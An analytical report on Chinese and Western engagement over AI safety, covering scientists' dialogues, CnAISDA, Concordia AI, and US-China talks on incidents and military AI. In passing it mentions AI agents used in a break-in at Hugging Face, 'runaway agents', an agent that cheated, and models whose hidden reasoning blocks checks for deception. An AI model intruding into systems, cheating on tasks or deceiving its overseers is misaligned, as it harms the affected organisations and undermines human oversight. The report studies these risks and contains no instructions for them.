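CAICT released its revised safety pledge for companies at the same conference. Two of its staff had just signed the Shanghai statement. Companies now promised to help prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in global dialogues on safety. Five more companies joined the original 17. However, the drafters didn't define the frontier risks and removed an earlier reference to agents and embodied AI. CAICT also published 43 common practices for keeping the pledge, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company does.

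Two of Z.ai's leaders signed IDAIS statements in 2024. Two years later, by SemiAnalysis's count, no major Chinese developer had published a full set of frontier risk tests with a model, so outsiders can't check whether Z.ai's models cross the lines its chief executive endorsed. But in September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is more cautious than publishing everything at once. The company may have had the Beijing statement in mind, or it may have been worried about regulators, customers or its reputation.

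One statement also leads to others. *Individual Signatories*, from Global Call for AI Red Lines, lists Tang Jie of Z.ai and Brian Tse among the initial signatories of this separate international appeal. Their signatures show that the idea has kept some Chinese supporters, but not that the dialogues won it new ones.

Most participants probably needed little persuading that AI safety matters. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, years before the Ditchley Park meeting, and Yao and Zhang helped convene the first dialogue. A dialogue can still give such people a text to show to officials and colleagues at home. That may be its main use, but the effects are harder to see because private conversations in Beijing leave no public record.

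### Chinese scientists and the *International AI Safety Report*

The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio and colleagues explain how they organised the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. A group that large can't agree to every sentence of a long scientific report, as the signatories of a two-page statement can.

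Chinese scientists contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* mainly as advisers. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the 2026 edition, and Zeng Yi appears in its author list among what seem to be the national nominees. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was more directly involved in earlier editions, co-writing the 2024 interim report and the full 2025 report.

The rule about discretion largely determined how the experts could handle disagreement. Governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate change reports line by line, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. Bengio's group could describe a dispute between scientists and leave it open without first asking Beijing or Washington to accept the wording. In exchange, the report binds nobody, and Zeng's name on it doesn't mean that any Chinese ministry agrees with the findings. The author list also doesn't show which passages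 he, Yao or Zhang may have questioned or changed.

Writing reports with Chinese scientists seems to have a limited effect on the wording of Chinese policy. Three prominent Chinese scientists contributed to the report, but the policy on agents that Chinese regulators issued three months later defines loss of control less strictly than the report does. The regulators may have had good reasons for their looser definition.

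The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China was among its backers, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter that sharply criticised the US decision. American scientists still contributed. Scientific cooperation of this kind can continue after a government withdraws, at least for one edition.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI works in Beijing all year, unlike visiting scientists, who leave after three days. Part of its work is to explain China to foreigners. It published an English analysis of version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework nine days after the Chinese release and shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. In late October 2026, when foreign readers might easily have concluded that China's new export controls on AI meant the end of open-weight models, it explained why they did not. Its yearly survey of Chinese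 safety work began as a set of slides (*The State of AI Safety in China* from 2024 has 107) and now has an interactive website.

The organisation also summarises its events in Chinese on WeChat. It helped write the thresholds and procedures in Shanghai AI Lab's framework, and its technical staff then contributed to the lab's tests of 18 models. This work with the lab is probably its most valuable contribution for Chinese readers and developers, because the lab's staff now have written procedures that they can apply to their next model. Nobody outside the lab knows whether it has ever delayed a release because of these procedures.

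Readers can connect the results on Concordia AI's own monitoring platform with particular developers, which they usually cannot do with CAICT's tests. A manager at Alibaba can see how Qwen compares with Claude. An engineer who wants more time for safety work could cite a bad result internally, and a company worried about its reputation abroad might try to improve its score. So far, Concordia AI has used the platform to document trends but has not shown that the platform changed any of them, and in 2026 the trend in loss-of-control risk was poor.

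Every summer, Concordia AI also brings Chinese and foreign experts together at WAIC in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, its 2024 forum covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation, and speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Zeng and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan. Bengio and Zhou returned for the 2026 event, the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance with Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations.

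The change of subject shows that Chinese and foreign experts can now discuss self-improving AI in public. Developers may not share their concern, since Graylin and colleagues found little interest in loss of control among Chinese laboratories at the same conference. Tse told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

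Some of the organisation's work is private. In 2025 it held a workshop on early warning and AI crises at WAIC in Shanghai, which led to a second workshop with the same partners in Munich in early 2026. The Shanghai participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak frankly, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether anyone changed an emergency plan as a result.

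Concordia AI now has several roles that could conflict. It tests Chinese developers, invites people from the same field to its forum, advises one important laboratory and describes all of them to foreign readers. Its *Special Edition* describes the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab as China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models. That may well be true, but the claim comes from a co-author of the framework. There is little sign that these ties have made its reporting less critical, since it has published unflattering results about developers' safety. The greater weakness is that many of its foreign readers rely on this one organisation for their picture of Chinese safety work and have few ways to check it.

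### The Cambridge-Beijing workshops and training

Zeng Yi and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh began their workshop series in 2019, four years before the first dialogue. The first workshop led to the 2020 paper on misunderstanding and mistrust. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that the paper had also been published in Chinese and that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had launched a series of translations of influential papers and reports.

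By the third workshop, in 2022, the series had become less Chinese and more global. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists eight invited speakers, whose backgrounds include Brazil, Russia, South Africa and New Zealand. None of them worked for a Chinese institution, although one was at UNESCO's Beijing office. The panel discussed which values countries share, which uses of AI need special attention and how to build an inclusive network. These are reasonable questions for people meeting for the first time, but the answers would give engineers little practical guidance. The organisers put the recordings on YouTube, which China blocks.

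The two chairs' partnership has outlasted the series. Both have since signed IDAIS statements, Zeng in 2023 and 2024 and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2025, and in November 2025 they led the World Internet Conference report on shared tools and emergency protocols. Their six years of working together don't prove that the workshops led to the report, because they might have started working together anyway. But the later proposals were far more specific than the questions of 2022, as one would expect if trust takes years to build.

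Longer exchanges could teach a doctoral student how to test a model for deception, which a workshop can't. The 2020 paper recommended such exchanges, but the team announced translations, which don't require visas. Little public information exists about safety fellowships and courses open to Chinese researchers, so it is hard to estimate how many people have taken one or what they did afterwards. The dialogues have admitted a few younger people, including Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three of the four statements.

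### Which research can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes between coordination, in which parties agree on a view or pursue a goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. IDAIS statements are an example of coordination, while the American and British safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested an OpenAI model in 2024. American and Chinese university researchers also collaborate. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

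Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research by the risks of working on them jointly. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might also reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
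|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents, get the best ratings because they mostly put existing knowledge into writing. Verification also rates well because it can be limited to checking claims both sides already know about. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips might still learn how the guards work, and a dishonest partner might build in a way to fake compliance.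 Publishing the verification software and paying people to find flaws in it would reduce the second risk.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk, because testers must draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the same techniques can make it more capable. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and developers have since built this into some reasoning models. Tests for biological or cyber risks also depend on knowledge that governments want to keep secret.

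These ratings are judgements based on examples, not on measured cases of harm, and the study doesn't estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. That omission matters most for protocols, which are safe largely because they transfer little new knowledge. A laboratory might adopt one and learn nothing new about its models. But an agreed definition of an AI incident could prevent a false alarm between governments, which would be very valuable even if engineers learned nothing from it.

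None of the study's 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding areas where cooperation is safe. Chinese reviewers might have ranked the risks differently. China is the study's main example of a country that bends international standards to its advantage, though the authors call this an exception. A Chinese company might worry instead about standards that favour the companies already in the lead, or about foreign inspectors in its data centres.

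Chinese scholars have shown some interest in the subject. In March 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed Saad Siddiqui, one of the study's lead authors. He said verification was a key issue for governments, while enthusiasm for AI safety summits had faded, and he called for AI research institutions and national laboratories in different countries to collaborate.

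The study rates some joint work on evaluations as fairly safe, including sharing software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, and sharing tests of bias or false statements. A Chinese and a Western laboratory could therefore use the same tools while keeping their test questions about weapons private. They would then have to trust each other's reports of the most important results. Audits whose reported results outsiders can check, one kind of verification the study discusses, would reduce that need for trust, which is a good reason to work on them first.

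## How does safety advice reach Chinese policymakers?

An audit protects people only if the developer has to accept it, and in China only the government can require that. Researchers who want mandatory tests or delayed releases therefore need officials to act on their advice. Chinese scholars can approach ministries directly, while foreign researchers depend on talks between governments or on Chinese colleagues to pass on their ideas.

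### From a scholar's comment to a rule

Academics are often the main channel for new policy ideas in China, according to Singer and colleagues. Ministries put them on expert committees, standards bodies ask them to write test procedures, and regulators invite comments on draft rules. Scholars also send officials internal reports that the public never sees. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders.

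This access has limits. University presidents are generally Party officials, so universities choose research priorities that fit national goals. A professor will probably find it easier to warn a ministry about AI-assisted cyberattacks than to propose that outsiders inspect the state's own AI systems.

The 2023 rules on generative AI changed a lot between the draft and the final version. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required companies to guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate. If a chatbot produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain the model so that it wouldn't happen again. No engineer could promise either, because a language model learns from far more text than anyone can check, and retraining makes a bad answer rarer without ruling it out. The final version, published in July, asked companies to take effective measures to improve their data,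 dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems that their developers don't offer to the public.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says experts helped change the rules, though she belongs to the community she credits. Singer and colleagues point to another cause. After the pandemic lockdowns, the Party wanted economic growth, and the final version of the rules called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. The two explanations are compatible, because leaders who already wanted looser rules still needed someone to tell them which requirements were impossible to meet.

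In this case expert advice made the rules more workable and less strict. Companies wanted the same changes, so it is hard to tell how much influence the experts would have had on their own. An expert who asks the CAC to delay a profitable release can't expect that support from companies.

Advice calling for more caution has reached policymakers slowly. In 2021, a committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua called for human control of AI, and the idea appeared in Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech five years later. Xi made the same point to Donald Trump in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Xi may not have got the idea from the committee, since many countries' AI principles contain it. The principle also doesn't specify what any company should do.

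### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA is the clearest case of Chinese scholars building an institution from an idea they encountered abroad. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

In May 2023, several Chinese academics and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park that November, a decision that was controversial in Britain. The British and American governments used the occasion to announce the first two AI safety institutes, and some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want one for China.

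They first showed this publicly in June 2024, at BAAI's yearly conference. The physicist Max Tegmark, who works in the United States, raised the subject on a panel, and several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically. A month later, the Party's Third Plenum set the goal of an oversight system for AI safety. The official explanation of this goal mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province interpreted the goal more broadly in an article for *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, where he called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models under control.

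Several groups then competed to become China's institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September, a slide in his speech at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This probably explains why some accounts date CnAISDA to 2024. CnAISDA launched publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch.

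The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) still matches Zeng's slide, with development first and *anquan* second. The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety first and calls the research network an association. A foreign safety institute therefore sees a body concerned mainly with safety, while a Chinese official sees the usual pairing of development and *anquan*.

### A network that speaks for China abroad

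CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed research centres such as BAAI, and research bodies of the industry ministry. The government avoided choosing between rivals by including several of them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations. Tsinghua is at the centre of the Chinese network, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

The most surprising member is CCID, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and also works for the military industry, but has had little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among the safety experts. If it represents industry, the membership reflects the same balance as the Chinese name.

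Yao gives CnAISDA scientific authority. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has publicly praised his work in a letter. In 2024 he warned the Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue knows how policy gets made, since he advises the State Council and his institute recommends rules for AI in China. Fu Ying has the diplomatic contacts. CnAISDA's website doesn't mention her, but she wrote a newspaper article in English about the launch, and her centre at Tsinghua has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks.

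CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a single Chinese partner outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to discuss such matters. Its legal standing is vague, and although its leaders have credibly claimed the government's support, outsiders don't know exactly how it is connected to the government. Unlike Britain's institute, which tests models itself, CnAISDA leaves testing to members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, which were already doing it.

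Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. This is likely, but it doesn't explain why the network took up catastrophic risks. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, and China could have joined the same discussions with a programme that also left this out. The experts who designed CnAISDA seem to have used the government's wish for representation to get official backing for their own concern about these risks.

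Carnegie's researchers suggested treating the July 2025 Shanghai conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. The result was mixed, since the conference produced only a vague pledge from CAICT and voluntary thresholds from Shanghai AI Lab. CnAISDA's members have gained influence since then, for example through TC260's working group on AI safety. This fits Carnegie's forecast that CnAISDA would matter mostly by strengthening its members, but they were important before they joined and might have gained this influence anyway.

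### From Geneva to a nuclear agreement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as fairly friendly but without concrete results. The two governments published separate accounts and started no joint project. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected strongly to limits on chip sales.

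In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs reports the talks and the agreement without claiming that one led to the other.

The agreement leaves a lot open. For example, an officer might make the final decision while an AI system detects the supposed attack, assesses it and recommends a response, all within minutes. Sun Chenghao of Fu Ying's centre thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communication systems is unrealistic. AI Safety in China reports that he instead wants China and the United States to agree on detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026, they agreed only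 to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The talks move to the trade negotiators

The two governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Geopolitechs writes that after Trump returned to office in 2025, Washington was lukewarm about a dialogue on safety and more interested in chips. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a safety dialogue. Trump then told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he wanted some.

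Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI. It was the first only within the trade negotiations, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

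Calling it the first reflects a change in who runs the talks. In Geneva the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the State Department and the National Security Council led the American one. In 2026 a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade faced the American treasury secretary. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* reports that when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the new dialogue's first meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department. This matters for outreach because a former diplomat like Fu Ying has her best contacts in the foreign ministry, which no longer seems to be in charge.

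Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 26 September both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for Trump's "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording line by line. They still agreed on little, since neither statement defines an incident or names an office to run the channel.

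### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

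Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for communication and coordination against AI's safety risks. The next day Trump told reporters they were "going to do some joint guardrails". WGCU notes that nobody had announced what these would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how the two countries would apply them. His remark was still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

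In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The first version would cover a ship's defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but the second would probably allow the system to operate.

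No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The 2024 nuclear agreement was also short, but the White House announced it in formal language that later governments can cite. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved, as Bessent requires, but would decide little.

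United Daily News reported that the dialogue's next session would be on 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would pick up the phone?

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how Washington would assure Beijing that it hadn't attacked deliberately if AI agents from an American laboratory broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid. The incident channel is meant for this kind of case. In the same article, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asks who would staff each end of the channel and what would count as an incident. An incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

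Bessent has partly answered the second question. In September he said he wanted a common understanding of the main risks and named runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Better definitions can't ensure that a government learns of an attack in time to warn another. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. If the victim had been a Chinese company, an American official might have had nothing to tell Beijing while the attack was under way. A government can warn another only about what its own developers know and report, so the channel needs fast connections between each laboratory and its government as well as between the two governments.

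Both sides must also want to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though Beijing had the means to communicate. An AI incident would be less likely to end in a declined call if technical staff had already used the channel for routine matters, such as correcting a false report about a model.

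### Did Beijing come to Geneva only to listen?

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, thinks the earlier talks worked poorly as safety talks but were an effective way for China to learn about American thinking. In her view, China sent diplomats who lacked the technical knowledge to discuss AI risks.

The list of participants partly supports her. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, and that this was unusual because other offices normally handle technical negotiations on AI. But the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the CAC, the main regulator of generative AI, also took part. The list doesn't show whether their delegates understood how to test a model.

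Hart's two complaints are in some tension, because diplomats without technical training are poor collectors of technical secrets. They could still learn which AI capabilities worried US officials and how the US planned to control them, and report this to experts at home. They would also have little to offer in return. On this reading, the Americans, who had sent senior officials specialised in AI safety and critical technologies, gave away more than they got, even if everyone behaved correctly.

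Beijing had a more ordinary reason to send its America specialists, which was to stabilise relations with Washington. Geopolitechs compares the AI talks with earlier climate talks, which China used for that purpose as well as for technical discussion. A government with that goal would put diplomats in charge. This doesn't refute Hart, since a meeting meant to improve relations can still be useless for safety.

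Chinese scholars also object to one-sided talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges on incidents, test methods and simulated attacks if both sides contribute. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarises, she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" that Washington alone defines. Hart found a similar kind of reciprocity lacking in Geneva.

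The Biden administration said that an open channel on AI risks was part of managing competition responsibly. Bessent also defends talking to a rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump can approve such talks more easily because he is confident in America's lead. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely. Hart's warning is most useful as advice on running the meetings. For example, each side could describe one of its own tests before hearing about the other's.

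In 2026 the lack of technical knowledge may affect both countries. Bessent ran a hedge fund before he joined the government, and He Lifeng made his career in economic planning. They can agree to exchange methods for testing models, but someone else will have to explain them. If CAICT and its American counterpart send engineers to the next session, Hart's criticism will be much weaker.

### Did unofficial dialogue lead to any official step?

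Unofficial dialogues may have helped Chinese officials understand the American position before they had to respond to it in the nuclear agreement of 2024. Fu Ying's centre had been discussing AI and national security with American think tanks for years. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva meeting, the Brookings Institution published an article by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl about laying the groundwork for official talks. American officials didn't need the dialogues to come up with the idea, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear weapons. It is plausible that the dialogues helped on the Chinese side, but the evidence is limited to timing and personal ties.

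The incident channel has a similar history. Concordia AI's crisis workshops and the World Internet Conference report on early warning came before it. Just before Trump's visit in May, Xiao Qian of Fu Ying's centre recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents, along with joint exercises and a dialogue on terms. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

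Events offer a competing explanation. Bessent mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model when he announced the plan for talks in May, and Hugging Face when he explained the channel in September. Governments have known about hotlines since the Cold War, so an official who had just read about OpenAI's agents could have thought of one without advice from a workshop. Trump also became interested in guardrails as technical outages were growing in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director.

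The founding of CnAISDA is the Chinese decision with the best-documented link to foreign contact, because Singer and colleagues interviewed people instead of relying on dates. By their account, Chinese experts saw the new institutes at Bletchley Park and then campaigned for one at home. The case shows that Chinese experts can bring a foreign idea home and win support for it, although it is uncertain whether CnAISDA counts as an official body. Because Bletchley was an official summit, the case provides less evidence about whether private meetings between scientists would have been enough.

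Citations can show how an idea travelled more reliably than dates can. In May 2026 CICIR, the think tank close to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on relations with Washington. AI Safety in China reports that the essay cited the *International AI Safety Report* on how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, used Mythos as an example, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems. A report by an international group of scientists had therefore reached analysts who advise Chinese leaders on security. No one has yet traced its argument to a government decision. A former negotiator's account of where a sentence in an official text came from would be better evidence of influence than another list of meetings and dates.

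### China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing prefers to discuss AI in a larger group of countries. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries and coordinate rules. The proposal fits their position that countries should set AI standards by broad agreement, with the United Nations at the centre, rather than leave them to a few rich countries.

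Chinese officials repeat this position when Washington forms groups without China. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Beijing nevertheless joined a dialogue that excludes all but two countries.

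A large organisation would be a poor place to handle an emergency between China and the United States, which build most frontier models. Many governments would have to agree on a text, and most of them have no such models to test. But those governments have a reason to want to take part. Their companies and citizens download Chinese and American models, so an incident could easily begin on their computers, and the channel between Beijing and Washington doesn't include a contact for them.

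## Can engagement with China on AI safety do harm?

Some critics think that working with China on AI safety can make the world less safe, even with a wider organisation or a better hotline. They fear that it passes useful technology to China's military, gives Americans false reassurance, or lends credibility to a government whose companies release poorly protected models. Some supporters of engagement fear instead that Western advocacy makes AI safety look like an American plan to hold China back, which would hurt the Chinese experts who argue for AI safety.

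### Safety methods that make AI more useful

Some safety research has made AI much more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making AI do what people intend. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT from a language model that merely continued text. If an American laboratory had taught Chinese colleagues in 2021 how to make the method work well, it might have seen this as help with safety, but it would also have taught them part of how to build ChatGPT, the product that started the AI boom.

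Armies also want reliable AI, such as drones that turn back when ordered to, so a method that makes a system obey can also make it a better weapon. Police forces and censors similarly benefit from models that are harder to trick.

So far, American officials have complained about China gaining from distillation, the training of models on the output of other models, rather than from engagement on AI safety. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects American civilian networks accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware. The targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. According to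 Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies also named Z.ai. They said that Chinese companies sent requests by several routes to get around access rules, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also said distillation is common, including among American companies. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about copying someone else's model without permission. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

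The scale is large if the American figures are right. ChinaTalk reports that in February Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in Chinese campaigns against its models, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax, and that a campaign by Alibaba reported in September involved 151 million. Companies that lose business to cheaper Chinese models have an interest in publicising such numbers, and outsiders can't easily check them.

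In distillation, one company takes what another has not offered, usually to gain general abilities such as programming. In a safety exchange, the owner chooses what to share and can explain how a test works without giving anyone the model's answers. This distinction matters in practice because some companies do both. Z.ai's chief executive signed the Beijing statement on red lines two years before the American agencies accused his company of distillation.

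Sharing transcripts is a harder case. A laboratory that wants to show colleagues how an agent cheated would naturally send a full record of the agent's actions. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies can train on an agent's visible actions even if its reasoning is hidden, because they can run the code it wrote and check that it works. A few dozen transcripts would hardly matter next to 151 million exchanges, but a large shared archive of an agent's best work might matter.

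According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put its companies about 13 months ahead of China's, and that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch AI measures, so safety workshops can have done little to narrow it. The estimate is too rough, though, to rule out a small contribution from them. The other channels ChinaTalk lists include stolen secrets and blog posts about promising techniques.

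Distillation can also make AI less safe. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an earlier warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the practice can strip away guardrails. He meant guardrails that keep a model politically neutral, but a copy could also lose the original's refusal to help with weapons. To prevent copying, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, so outside researchers in both China and the US can no longer check it for signs of deception.

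An easy way to test the objection that safety outreach helps China's military is to check what Chinese military papers cite. According to Rozen and Vicens, Reuters found in July that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the output of leading American models. If military papers also relied on alignment methods that foreigners had taught at workshops, the objection would be much stronger. Papers that relied only on published methods would be weak evidence, because the military could have read about those methods without a workshop.

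### McGuire's case for pressure

The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a reassuring agreement that went badly wrong. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and signed the convention, along with the Soviet Union, in 1972. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so American officials learned nothing from the Soviet signature about what Soviet laboratories were doing. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme for well over a decade.

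Chris McGuire expects just as little good faith from China on AI. He led policy on AI and China at Joe Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. Like Melanie Hart, he complains that China sent diplomats to the 2024 talks. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

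McGuire still accepts talks if they deal only with safety and leave out export controls. At the same time, he wants "maximum pressure" to stop China from buying American AI chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them or making its own with American tools. He thinks this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Beijing would then see American AI as a serious threat and want limits on it. It would also keep to a deal, for fear that Washington would use its superior models to detect any cheating.

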